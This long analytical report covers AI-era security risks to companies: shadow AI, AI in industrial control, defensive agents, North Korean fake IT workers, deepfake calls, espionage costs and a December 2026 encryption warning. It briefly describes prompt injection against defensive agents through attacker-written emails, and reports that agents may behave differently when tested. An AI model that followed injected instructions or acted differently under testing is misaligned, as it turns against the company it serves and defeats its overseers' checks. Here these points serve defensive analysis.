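The NCSC warned that when an employee pastes customer data into a consumer service, the provider may store the data or use it to improve the service, and the employer loses control of it. It also warned that an unapproved agent can give an attacker a way in, because anyone who exploits the agent gains its data and privileges.

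These are mostly presumed risks. The NCSC said that giving unapproved tools access to company data "likely" increases the risk of breaches, but the reports of its post do not mention a count of actual leaks. The figures from industry are hard to interpret:

- Thomson Reuters cites IBM research in which one in five UK companies had already had a data leak tied to generative AI. This is evidence of actual leaks, but it does not show how serious they were or whether the tools were unapproved.
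- Nasstar's *Shadow AI triples in a year*, an IT company's summary of Verizon's 2026 survey, has a headline about 45% of employees using unapproved tools. In the text, 45% is the share who regularly use AI tools on work devices, and employers may have approved some of those.

The NCSC advised companies to reduce shadow AI rather than try to eliminate it. Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, said companies could not block every AI tool and should talk openly with staff about which ones they want to use. This seems sensible, because employees who fear punishment will hide their tools, and the company will then not know where its data has gone. NCSC Ireland, in its *2026 NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), likewise told public bodies to set rules for AI tools that staff already use informally.

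### Foreign AI services

When a company uses an AI service hosted abroad, another country's laws may apply to its data. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports that the NCSC told organisations to consider where a hosted model is located and which legal jurisdictions apply. This advice matters particularly when companies use AI to find software vulnerabilities, since a list of unpatched ones would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

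Some governments have banned particular services for their own staff. In February 2025, Australia's Department of Home Affairs ordered federal bodies to remove products of the Chinese company DeepSeek from their systems. The order did not apply to private companies.

Running a downloaded model on the company's own computers avoids sending data to the developer, but the model is still vulnerable to prompt injection. A company that uses a service from a friendly country risks suddenly losing access to it, as allied governments did in June 2026 with two of Anthropic's models.

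### AI in plants and pumping stations

An AI system's mistakes are more dangerous when it helps run physical equipment. On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from the Five Eyes countries, Germany and the Netherlands published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The first of its four principles is to understand the particular risks that AI brings to operational technology, according to CDO Magazine's *CISA Unveils 4 Principles for the Secure Integration of AI* (2025).

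CISA and its partners gave two examples of such risks. The first is drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as conditions change. A model that learned to recognise a failing pump from its vibrations may raise false alarms or miss real faults after the company installs a different pump. The second is that AI could lead a plant to bypass its safety processes.

The agencies asked operators to monitor AI systems continuously and to set up clear "human-in-the-loop" processes, in which a person checks or approves what the system does. At a water company, for instance, a model might forecast demand and propose a pumping schedule, while an operator decides whether to use it. Equipment that does not depend on the model should still stop the pumps if the pressure gets too high.

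Operators need to know enough to disagree with the model, but someone who has accepted its schedule every day for two years may no longer notice a bad one. Supplying the model with data from the plant also adds a connection, which attackers could use if it carries commands as well as readings.

### Defending with AI without adding new weaknesses

The same agencies want companies to use more AI for defence. The Five Eyes agencies urged this in June 2026, seven weeks after telling organisations to keep agents to low-risk tasks. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which announces a blog post written with the NCSC, mentions strengthening systems and improving threat detection among AI's defensive uses. In July the Australian Signals Directorate called agents a potentially "powerful force multiplier" for defenders, in the same notice that discussed the Hugging Face break-in.

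An AI agent that defends a company's computers is hard to keep low-risk. It needs control over every computer it might have to isolate after an infection. It also has to read material written by attackers, such as phishing emails and the text they type into login pages. An intruder could hide a prompt in that material to try to make the agent act against the company.

MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) rejects the idea that companies must fight AI with AI. Attacks spread automatically long before language models existed. The WannaCry ransomware moved between networks without human direction and reached an estimated 3 to 16 million computers, which shows that speed alone does not require an AI defence. But WannaCry relied on a single exploit, whereas an AI agent can try another method when one fails, so older automatic attacks are only a partial guide to attacks by agents.

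The Australian Signals Directorate advises companies to begin with lower-risk uses and give agents more autonomy only as confidence in them grows. But that confidence is hard to measure. In the May guidance, the agency and its partners acknowledged that gaps in current tests make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably, and that agents may behave differently when someone is testing them. A company could therefore watch an agent perform well for six months and still not know how it would respond to a skilled attacker.

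The FBI's December advice raises a similar problem. It recommends automatic containment, but also human approval before a system that reads untrusted material changes any settings. Read literally, the second rule would stop an AI agent from isolating a computer on the basis of an attacker's email without that approval. Companies can follow both recommendations if the agent only flags the danger and a fixed, tested rule triggers a narrow response that staff can easily reverse.

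That division of labour works for many tasks. An agent can search the company's own code for flaws or sort alerts without being able to change anything. It may still miss an attack or waste an analyst's time, but a manipulated agent would do much less damage. Digital Watch reports that the NCSC recommended having both AI and people check the flaws that AI finds, and investing in people as well as tools.

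It is less clear whether the approach will work for more ambitious plans. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* describes a proposed national system of agents that would find and fix weaknesses in government and critical networks. According to Computer Weekly, the NCSC envisaged that these agents would not necessarily need human intervention. Yet in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, from September, Chismon argued that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. He quoted security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' are political. For example, a criminal may simply move on after their agent crashes a server, but a hospital whose agent does the same has to answer for any delay to treatment.

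Small companies have the least control over AI agents, because agents often come with security or accounting software they already use. These companies may be unable to change an agent's permissions, but they can ask the supplier what the agent can do without approval and whether they can turn those actions off.

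## False applicants, cloned voices and approaches to staff

Employees, like AI agents, need access to a company's systems, so an intruder may apply for a job to get it. North Korea has placed thousands of IT workers in foreign companies this way. Other attackers imitate a colleague on a call, or pose as recruiters to win over existing employees.

### How North Korea gets its workers hired

The worker, who may live in North Korea, China or Russia, applies for a remote job under a stolen or invented identity. A paid helper in the United States, whom the FBI calls a facilitator, receives the laptop the company sends its new employee. The helper keeps the laptop connected at home so that the worker can control it from abroad while appearing to be in America. Investigators call a home that hosts these laptops a laptop farm.

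Fortune (2025) reported that one facilitator, Christina Chapman, also installed remote-access software and filled out identity forms. A judge ordered her to forfeit $284,000 that was due to the North Koreans and to pay another $176,850, the amount she had charged for her help.

The North Korean government receives an estimated 85–90% of the revenue its IT workers generate, according to the FBI notice *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (13 October 2026). It spends some of this money on nuclear weapons, so an employer that pays one of these workers may be unknowingly breaking sanctions.

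Many of the workers are skilled and do the job they were hired for. The greater danger to the employer is their access. The FBI found that the workers almost always copy data, because most have to record their screens to show their superiors what they did that day. Some have extorted their employers, and others have passed information to North Korean hackers who steal cryptocurrency.

### What AI adds

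AI helps most with getting hired. *How AI services power the DPRK's IT contracting scams* (2025), by the login company Okta, describes how the scheme's organisers used AI services to write and criticise CVs, translate messages, run mock interviews by webcam and test whether an application would pass an employer's automated screening. According to Fortune (2025), CrowdStrike's investigators found that the workers had also used AI to forge thousands of identities, alter photographs and mask their appearance in interviews.

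Welling, Shaheen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a law firm's guide for employers, that some workers use AI to do the job itself, which helps one person hold several full-time positions at once. The FBI (2025) listed help with buying AI models among the services American facilitators provide.

In a joint warning of 31 July 2026, the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), eleven governments named AI as a tool these workers use. One of the warning signs for employers is a profile with unnatural phrases that suggest poor machine translation. The governments acknowledged in the same entry that language models can now produce convincing text, so this sign is least likely to catch the workers who use the best tools.

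None of these documents measures how much difference AI has made. The scheme predates today's language models, as American prosecutors have traced one group's work back to 2019. Welling and colleagues cite threat researchers who found a 220% rise in the number of infiltrated companies over twelve months and linked it to generative AI. But remote work had also become more common, and employers who have read about the scheme are more likely to discover it.

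The workers' recent methods suggest that, even with AI, there is still a good deal they cannot do from abroad. In October the FBI reported that they were paying Americans to appear on camera, give fingerprints and take drug tests, often choosing people in financial trouble. The workers would have less reason to pay someone to sit through an interview if face-swapping software reliably fooled employers. They also hired freelancers in Pakistan, India and Nigeria to do the work for a fraction of the salary.

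### Firms, money and prosecutions

American prosecutors have brought a steady series of cases, mostly against facilitators, because the workers themselves are out of reach.

| Case | Firms affected | Earned by the scheme | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman | More than 300 | Over $17 million | Sentenced July 2025 |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | More than 100 | Over $5 million | Sentenced April 2026 |
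| Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince, separately | Almost 70 | $1.2 million | 18 months in prison each, May 2026 |
| Oleksandr Didenko, who sold stolen identities | 40 | Not stated | 60 months in prison |
| Ohio indictment | More than 70 | About $3 million | 14 people charged, October 2026 |

The first row's figures come from The Week's *North Korea's army of fake IT workers*, which does not name Chapman but appears to describe her case. The Wangs' scheme used the identities of at least 80 Americans, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. The figures for Knoot and Prince come from CyberScoop's *American duo sentenced for hosting laptop farms for North Korean IT workers*. Theirs were the seventh and eighth such sentences in five months. Didenko sold identities that his customers used to get jobs,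 according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*.

In the latest case, in Ohio, the accused had held jobs under false identities from 2019 to 2025, according to Otto (2026) in *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*. Police arrested two Americans, but the other defendants remain at large. The victims included health-care, communications and manufacturing companies, according to The Hacker News' *U.S. Shuts Down Over 40 Laptop Farms, Charges 14* (2026). In late September, agents had also searched more than 40 homes in Texas. They seized about 187 devices in the operation, fewer than five per home if all of them came from Texas. That fits the FBI's observation that the workers now spread their laptops over more homes, so that losing one matters less.

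CrowdStrike, which helped the investigators, expected a raid on a laptop farm to have a limited, mostly local effect. The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026) reported that the workers were also applying for jobs outside IT, in healthcare and sales.

In the four cases where earnings are known, they averaged between about $17,000 and $57,000 per company, less than a year's pay for most programmers. A company would usually lose much more if the worker stole its source code.

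Estimates of the total vary widely. Welling and colleagues put it at $800 million a year, while Fortune quoted an FBI estimate of between hundreds of millions and $1 billion over five years, or at most $200 million a year. The $800 million figure may be more recent or cover more countries. The four cases come to about $26 million over several years, a small fraction of either estimate. Prosecutors may have found only a small part of the scheme, or the estimates may be too high.

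### A familiar face on a false call

A criminal who wants a single payment can impersonate an executive instead of getting hired. In early 2024, according to Hong Kong police, an employee of the British engineering company Arup received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the finance chief in London. The employee suspected fraud until a video call that seemed to include the finance chief and several colleagues. All of them were deepfakes, artificial video and audio of real people. The employee made 15 transfers worth a total of HK$200 million, about $25 million.

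A more recent campaign stole far more, mostly without deepfakes. The FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026), an alert of 12 November, describes a scheme that the bureau calls FaceStealer. It took more than $400 million in cryptocurrency over 18 months:

1. The hackers take over the messaging account of someone in the cryptocurrency business and invite that person's contacts to a video meeting.
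2. The link leads to an imitation of Zoom or Microsoft Teams, where the hackers play a webcam recording of the account's owner, often alongside recordings of other people.
3. Someone writes in the chat that the guest's sound is not working and suggests a fix. The fix installs malware.
4. The hackers steal the guest's cryptocurrency, sometimes months later when the balance has grown. They have also recorded the guest's face, which they use on the next victim.

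The FBI seized more than 900 such recordings. It found that the hackers had begun to make deepfakes of well-known people in the industry, but still relied "overwhelmingly" on genuine video. The hackers probably moved the conversation to the chat because a recording can't answer questions. Deepfakes could let them impersonate people they had never hacked. The scheme also threatens companies outside cryptocurrency, because the hackers tried it on people who maintain widely used free software.

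In May 2025 the FBI also warned that criminals were posing as senior US officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages, mostly to other officials and their contacts. They built up some trust and then sent a link that could give them access to the target's personal accounts. Companies face a similar risk from callers posing as a regulator or minister, since few employees know what the real person sounds like.

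### What the loss figures count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) contains the latest official figures. The bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received just over a million complaints in 2025, and for the first time it counted losses in complaints that involved AI.

| Type of fraud | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
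| Investment | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.0 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Employment | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |

Business email compromise is the fraud that matters most to companies. A criminal poses as an executive or supplier, or takes over a real email account, and tricks the company into sending money to the wrong place. Only 135 of nearly 25,000 such complaints were AI-related. The average loss in those 135 was about $224,000, compared with $123,000 across all business email compromise complaints, but a few very large thefts could account for the difference.

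According to PPC Land, the FBI labelled a complaint as AI-related when the person complaining had mentioned AI, so the figures are only a rough guide to how often AI was used. The true number is probably much higher, because a finance clerk who receives a perfectly written email cannot tell whether a model wrote it. Some victims may also blame AI when the impostor did not use it.

About 71% of the AI-related losses came from investment fraud, which mostly affects private individuals, so the $893 million total is a poor measure of what deepfakes cost companies. The employment fraud figure is also a poor measure of the North Korean scheme, because the FBI noted that false applicants generally seem to want access to private networks rather than money, and an employer may not count a salary as a loss if somebody did the work.

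### Recruiters who work for spies

Intelligence services also approach people who already have the access they want. In October 2023 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said that Chinese spies had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. In November 2025 MI5 warned members of Parliament about two recruiters' LinkedIn profiles that it linked to Chinese intelligence. A typical approach begins with flattery and an offer of well-paid consulting. The target writes a harmless report on a subject such as the battery industry and is later asked for more sensitive information. By then the target has accepted money and may find it hard to refuse.

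In September 2026 the FBI and its foreign partners warned about WaterPlum, a North Korean hacking group that infects computers through fake recruitment. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns US IT Workers as North Korean Hackers 'WaterPlum' Use AI* (2026) reports that the group's members used AI to swap their faces and infected at least 30,000 devices. They sent $10.71 million in cryptocurrency to North Korea. That averages only about $360 per device, but the hackers may also get into an employer's network if an applicant takes such an interview on a work laptop.

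In a November 2025 speech, Australia's ASIO (2025) described an Australian inventor who nearly went bankrupt after foreign manufacturers used stolen blueprints to mass-produce cheap copies of the invention. ASIO also said that companies connected to foreign intelligence services had tried to buy sensitive personal data and collaborate with researchers on sensitive technologies, approaches that don't require hacking and can look like ordinary business.

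ASIO's head, Mike Burgess, had predicted earlier that year that technology, "particularly artificial intelligence", would enable espionage, but he gave no probability or example. Spies can also steal AI itself. HR Dive reported that workers in the Wangs' scheme had accessed restricted data at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment, though they may have taken the job only for the salary and found the data there. The distillation that American agencies complained of in September 2026 is a clearer case of companies setting out to copy AI.

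The main joint advice for young technology companies is "Secure Innovation", which the Five Eyes' domestic security services launched in October 2023. Its five principles are to know the threats and to secure the company's environment, products, partnerships and growth. In practice, this means putting one director in charge of security, identifying the company's few critical assets, and limiting access to the staff who need it. It also means finding out who is behind an investor before showing them technical details. This is difficult for a company that is running out of money, because the investor who asks the most technical questions may be the only one making an offer.

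### How Australia put a price on espionage

ASIO has put the cost of espionage to Australia at A$12.5 billion in the financial year 2023–24. The figure comes from the Australian Institute of Criminology's *The cost of espionage* (2025), which ASIO paid for. It combines direct losses from known or probable spying with what governments, companies and universities spent preventing and responding to it.

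| Direct cost | Up to (A$ million) |
|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets and other intellectual property from businesses by hacking | 1,901 |
| Other cyber incidents at businesses | 1,194 |
| Intellectual property stolen from government, non-profit bodies and universities | 628 |
| Insiders at businesses | 325 |
| Insiders at universities | 25 |
| Cyber incidents at universities | 15 |

These items come to about A$4.1 billion, a third of the total. The rest consists of incidents at federal agencies and all spending on prevention and response. The Australian Institute of Criminology did not itemise it because the calculations used sensitive and classified data.

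It did explain its method for one part of that spending, the amount companies spend on cyber security because of spies. The researchers took each sector's operating costs and estimated the share spent on computing, the share of the computing budget spent on security, and the share of security spending due to espionage. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sector spends A$100 billion, of which 4% goes on computing, a tenth of that on security, and a fifth of the security spending is because of spies. The result is A$80 million. If the last share is really a tenth, the result is A$40 million. That share is very hard to know, since the same firewall keeps out both spies and thieves.

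The institute called its total an underestimate because nobody can price a lost military advantage and many thefts go unnoticed. This is reasonable, but the itemised losses are given as "up to" an amount, so they are upper estimates of what the institute could measure. The total mixes these with undisclosed estimates, so it is hard to describe confidently as a minimum.

Higginbottom (2025), in *ASIO’s $12.5 billion espionage bill doesn’t add up*, objected to the assumptions, the opaque data and ASIO's role in commissioning the report. These are fair complaints about a figure that supports the case for ASIO's own work. His objection to "speculative scenarios" is weaker, because the institute counted its imagined disasters, such as a week of sabotage costing A$5.9 billion, separately as costs that Australia may have prevented. Austin (2026) noted that the report did not estimate the cost of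 all the government's counter-espionage, which would make the total higher.

The A$12.5 billion is therefore best read as a rough measure of what Australia loses to spies and spends on stopping them. For a company deciding what to protect, the A$1.9 billion figure for stolen business secrets is more useful. The report does not break out AI's share of either figure.

### Checking people at hiring and afterwards

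An employer can make the North Korean scheme harder by interviewing applicants live on camera and comparing their faces with a government photo ID. Welling and colleagues also recommend calling referees on numbers the employer has found independently, since an applicant can supply a friend's number. According to ITPro's *FBI issues guidance for enterprises*, "soft" questions also help. Someone who claims to have grown up in Cleveland should be able to chat about the city, although they could get answers from a language model during the call.

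A paid American with a genuine ID would pass all these checks. The FBI therefore advises "identity in depth", its term for continuing to check after hiring and looking at several weak signs together. An employee may have a good explanation for changing bank accounts often, never turning on the camera or logging in at odd hours, but the three together justify a closer look. The new employee at the first team meeting should also be the person who was interviewed, and only the interviewer can confirm this.

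The employer has its best chance to catch the deception when it delivers the laptop, because someone has to receive it. Welling and colleagues suggest delivering only to a verified address, against photo ID, or having new employees collect the machine from a colleague. A sudden request to send it elsewhere is a warning sign. The company can then block remote-control programs it has not approved, but some facilitators plug in a small device that relays the screen and keystrokes without installing any software. Collecting the laptop in person means honest employees have to travel, and the company loses some of the convenience of hiring remotely.

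Companies that hire through staffing agencies depend on the agency's checks, so they should audit those too. They also need a plan for what to do if they discover a false employee. Welling and colleagues advise restricting the person's access and preserving the records, then watching for the same person to apply again under another name, using what they learned about the company's requirements. Final wages can create a legal conflict, because state law may require prompt payment while sanctions law generally forbids paying anyone who works for North Korea.

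### Checking payments and limiting what staff disclose

The most useful measure against a cloned voice or a false video call is to hang up and call back on a number the company already has, not one from the suspicious message. Replying through the same messaging account is also unsafe, because hackers may control a real account, as they did in the FaceStealer scheme. Calling back works equally well against a deepfake, a recording and a good mimic, so employees do not have to judge whether a face looks artificial.

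Companies can also require two people to approve any large payment or change of bank details. The second person should confirm the request separately, since criminals who can fake a meeting can invite both approvers to it. The rule has to apply to the chief executive too, because a criminal could otherwise get around it by imitating the chief executive and claiming to be in a hurry.

These checks cost little compared with the losses they can prevent. A company that makes 20 large payments a week and takes five extra minutes to check each one, at $50 an hour, would spend about $4,300 a year. The FBI puts the average loss from business email compromise at $123,000, so the checks would pay for themselves if they prevented one such fraud every 28 years.

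Staff can make themselves harder to target by disclosing less online. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) passed on ASIO's request that its members and people with security clearances be discreet about their access and their projects. A foreign recruiter can find targets by searching a professional network for "security clearance". But employees also use their profiles on these networks to find their next job, and a company that bans such profiles will annoy its staff and become less visible to good applicants. A narrower rule would let people name their employer and profession but not their clearance, their projects or the systems they administer.

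### The cost to genuine applicants

Like automatic containment rules, strict hiring checks mostly catch innocent people. Suppose 5,000 people apply for a company's remote jobs and ten of them are North Korean workers. A check that catches 90% of the false applicants and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine ones will flag nine false applicants and about 100 genuine ones. If the company rejects everyone it flags, more than nine in ten of those rejected will be genuine applicants.

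Foreign applicants are likely to suffer most if recruiters treat an accent, an Asian surname or clumsy English as a warning sign. This filter would also work badly, because many of the workers in the American cases used the stolen identities of US citizens. The FBI warned that lists of suspicious names block qualified applicants and can harm the people whose identities the workers stole. In the Ohio case, prosecutors say the conspirators filed false employment records in the names of more than 25 of these victims, who could now find it harder to get a job.

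American law limits how employers can screen applicants for fraud. Welling and colleagues warn that a company may face discrimination claims if it singles out applicants by national origin or demands more documents from them than the law requires, even if it is genuinely worried about fraud. They recommend the same checks for everyone in similar jobs, and written reasons based on facts such as a mismatched ID or an unexplained login location. A flagged applicant could then come to an office or meet a local employee before the company decides. If the applicant lives far from both, the company would have to pay for the trip or accept some risk.

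## The December 2026 warning about encryption

On 2 December 2026, American officials warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. They urged organisations to switch to newer algorithms sooner than planned, but did not name the affected algorithms or describe the discoveries. A company cannot tell whether someone has copied its encrypted traffic and is waiting for a way to read it.

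### Two discoveries in one week

Many people confused the warning with a different result published at the start of that week. On 30 November, Anthropic published research by one of its models on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the newest encryption standards. These standards are a form of post-quantum cryptography, which NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* defines as algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could break the older algorithms that most systems still use.

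Anthropic's model had found a theoretical quantum attack on some lattice schemes. Computer scientist Steve Bellovin joked in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that it would require a quantum computer larger than the universe. On 3 December, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the American standards for civilian cryptography, announced that it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards (NIST, 2026).

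The American warning of 2 December concerned algorithms that companies already use. In a joint statement, the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director wrote that American AI companies had disclosed the discoveries to the government, and judged that these did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA separately told the owners of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* reported that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's guidance.

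Britain confirmed the threat a day later. According to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse told journalists, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". He called it "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's lattice research. The NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

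The NSA signed both American messages, although *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) presented them as a disagreement between the government and the NSA. The messages were for different readers. Some military information must be kept secret for decades, so a threat that is years away is already urgent for the people who protect it.

The American wording rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread, so it would still be true if a few targets were already in danger. Whitehouse went further and said there was "no immediate threat". He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery and told the public not to worry about their bank accounts.

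AI's role in the discoveries is only partly clear. The three American agencies introduced the discoveries by describing how frontier models had solved open mathematical problems, and called the discoveries "SI advances". This strongly implies that models did much of the work. But the agencies did not name the companies or models, or explain how much their researchers contributed. When journalists asked Whitehouse who had made the discovery, he referred them to the NSA.

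### What encryption and signatures protect

When an employee logs in from home, the laptop and the company's server use a public-key algorithm to agree on a secret key over a line that others may be tapping. RSA, the oldest such algorithm in wide use, dates from 1978 and relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different mathematical problem and needs shorter keys. Once the two computers have a key, they use it to encrypt everything else they exchange, such as payroll records, customer files and product designs.

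A digital signature shows that a message or file came from the holder of a particular private key and that nobody has changed it since. Computers check signatures before they install an update, trust a website or accept a passkey. An attacker who could forge them could pass off malware as an update from a company's accounting software supplier.

Encrypted data is at risk earlier than signatures because an eavesdropper can record it now and decrypt it later. The recording includes the messages the two computers used to agree on a key. Anyone who later breaks the algorithm can work out the key and read the rest of the recording, even if the company has since changed algorithms. A forged login signature, by contrast, works only while some system still trusts the old algorithm. The NSA wrote that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Woollacott (2026) reported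 in September, in *G7 sounds alarm on quantum cyber threats*, that this practice was already a leading concern of security agencies.

How much this matters depends on how long the data must stay secret. Suppose an eavesdropper can read today's traffic in eight years, and a company needs four years to upgrade. A design sent today that must stay secret for ten years is already at risk, because the eavesdropper could read it two years too soon. Payment details that matter for only three years are safe, since even those sent just before the upgrade will be worthless by year seven. Bellovin pointed out that the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more, while he would not mind if someone read his shopping history by then.

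### What replacing an algorithm involves

A company must first find out where it uses cryptography. The NSA told operators to record which algorithms each system uses to agree on keys, sign data and issue certificates. A water company, for instance, would have to check its customer website, remote logins, backups and the modems at its pumping stations. Most of these use cryptography that someone else built in, and its staff may never have had reason to examine it.

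The company then depends on its suppliers. Two computers can use a new algorithm only if both support it, so upgrading the server does not protect its connection to a modem that no longer gets updates because its maker has gone out of business. The NSA warned that organisations that buy equipment without post-quantum protection may later have to replace the hardware.

Testing matters because the new algorithms need more space. An ordinary elliptic-curve signature is 64 bytes, while one made with the smallest version of ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, is about 2,400. A laptop can handle the larger signatures, but an old controller or a slow radio link may not be able to.

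During the rollout, many companies will use a hybrid, which combines an old algorithm with a new one so that an eavesdropper has to break both. Signatures are harder to change gradually. Valsorda (2026) explained in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that logins and certificates become secure only once a system no longer trusts any vulnerable key. If a company issues new certificates but its computers still accept the old kind, an attacker can forge an old certificate.

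The official deadlines allow several years for all this.

| Systems | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Most important US government systems, agreeing on keys | 2030 |
| Most important US government systems, signatures | 2031 |
| Remaining US government systems | 2035 |
| Highest-priority systems in British organisations | End of 2030 |

*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the American dates come from an executive order President Trump signed in June. NIST plans to publish a "more aggressive" timeline soon for retiring the older algorithms, according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026). The NCSC has kept its date. Whitehouse said some organisations had treated the British deadlines as more optional than the agency intended and insisted that they "aren't optional", but the NCSC cannot enforce them.

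Companies may have to change algorithms again. In 2005 the NSA urged organisations to move from RSA to elliptic curves. In 2015 it advised those that had not yet moved to save their money and wait for post-quantum algorithms, as Bellovin recalled. In December 2026 it accepted RSA with long keys as a stopgap and told operators to look for several kinds of elliptic curve. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility*, published the day after the American warning, advises organisations to make algorithms easier to change as part of their migration, and this history supports that advice. A company that can change an algorithm through a software setting will spend much less responding to the next warning than one that has built the algorithm into hardware.

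### What outside cryptographers have inferred

The agencies did not say which algorithms were affected, so outsiders have tried to infer this from the NSA's guidance. Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, noticed that the NSA told operators to check for elliptic curves other than two large ones. That would include the 256-bit curves that protect much of the internet. The NSA did not tell operators to check for RSA. Valsorda concluded that the 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also thought the attack worked on ordinary computers, because a better quantum method would not be a significant threat until somebody built a large quantum computer.

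His reading is plausible, but the list is weak evidence for it. Matishak and Martin noted that the NSA had not approved any of the listed algorithms for national security systems in the first place. The agency could therefore have published the same list even if the discovery concerned something else. Bellovin's inference that AI had made no progress against RSA has the same weakness, since the NSA's minimum length for RSA keys was not new.

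Other reports differ on which encryption is affected. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said that his company had received a briefing and that people should assume both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. According to Shostack (2026) in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, Prince later softened this, advising people to follow the NSA's guidelines. Soghoian reported that the security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a "reliable source" that P-256, a 256-bit elliptic curve, was broken. Schneier added that cryptographers use the word "broken" differently from most people.

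The best published attack on such a curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, or roughly ten trillion years at a billion billion steps a second. A new attack that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be a major advance in cryptography, but would still take about 40,000 years at that speed. One that took 2⁸⁰ steps would take only two weeks. The agencies have not indicated which of these is closer to the truth, though their calm suggests that the attack at least requires a great deal of computation.

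Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, was more cautious than Valsorda. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, he listed three possible explanations: a new attack on an algorithm in use, a quantum attack that needs a smaller machine, or a better way to correct errors in quantum computers. He thought no public information made any of them more likely than the others, but said all three were consistent with moving to post-quantum cryptography. A company can therefore decide what to install without knowing which explanation is correct, although knowing would help it decide how quickly to do so.

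### Why the agencies withhold the details

The agencies have not explained why they withheld the method and the algorithm's name, but one fairly obvious reason is that replacing a common algorithm takes years. A software maker, by contrast, can often fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. If the discoverers published their method now, other people could use it or improve on it before most systems had changed. Even naming the algorithm would help a foreign intelligence service decide what its own mathematicians and AI models should work on.

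The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. Soghoian asked whether the agency already knew of the weaknesses, and argued that the government's process for deciding whether to disclose flaws is biased towards secrecy. But if the NSA mainly wanted to exploit these weaknesses, urging so many organisations to stop using the affected systems would have been odd.

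Secrecy makes it harder for companies to decide which systems to upgrade first and allows rumours to spread. Soghoian understood that the experts who know the details have promised not to reveal them. He feared that frightened companies would rush their upgrades and cause outages. He also noticed that NIST, which companies would normally rely on for cryptography advice, had assessed Anthropic's published results but did not seem to have addressed the secret ones.

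The secret may not last long, since other researchers could make the same discovery. On 6 December Reuters reported, in a story carried by Geo News, that the NSA was considering restrictions on AI companies' cryptography research, including security clearances for researchers and a "first look" at findings for the government (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such work, and its headline quoted the objection that there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Companies and independent experts argued that controls would harm national security, according to *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026). On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it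 isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

The agencies could offer better evidence without publishing the method. Before releasing its lattice results, Anthropic showed them to a panel of outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group. A similar panel could examine the secret discovery and publish only its assessment of the severity. If the attack is already practical, the discoverers could also demonstrate it by recovering the private key to a test system set up by outsiders.

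### Deciding without the evidence

The December warning rests on a particular discovery that outsiders cannot check, so for now companies have to rely on the word of people who have seen more of the evidence. The June 2026 statement by the Five Eyes agencies also gave little evidence, but it described a general trend that anyone could compare with public tests.

The NCSC's confirmation is still some evidence that the discovery is valid, because its parent agency, GCHQ, employs mathematicians who could check the result themselves. But Whitehouse did not say who had checked it, so the NCSC may have been relying on the NSA. The eight technology companies have mixed interests, since several sell the cloud services that customers will upgrade to, but they also have to pay for their own upgrades.

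Companies have reason to change algorithms even without seeing the secret evidence. Cryptographers have known since the 1990s that a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, and NIST published the first replacements in 2024. The secret evidence affects only how much a company should pay to finish the change sooner.

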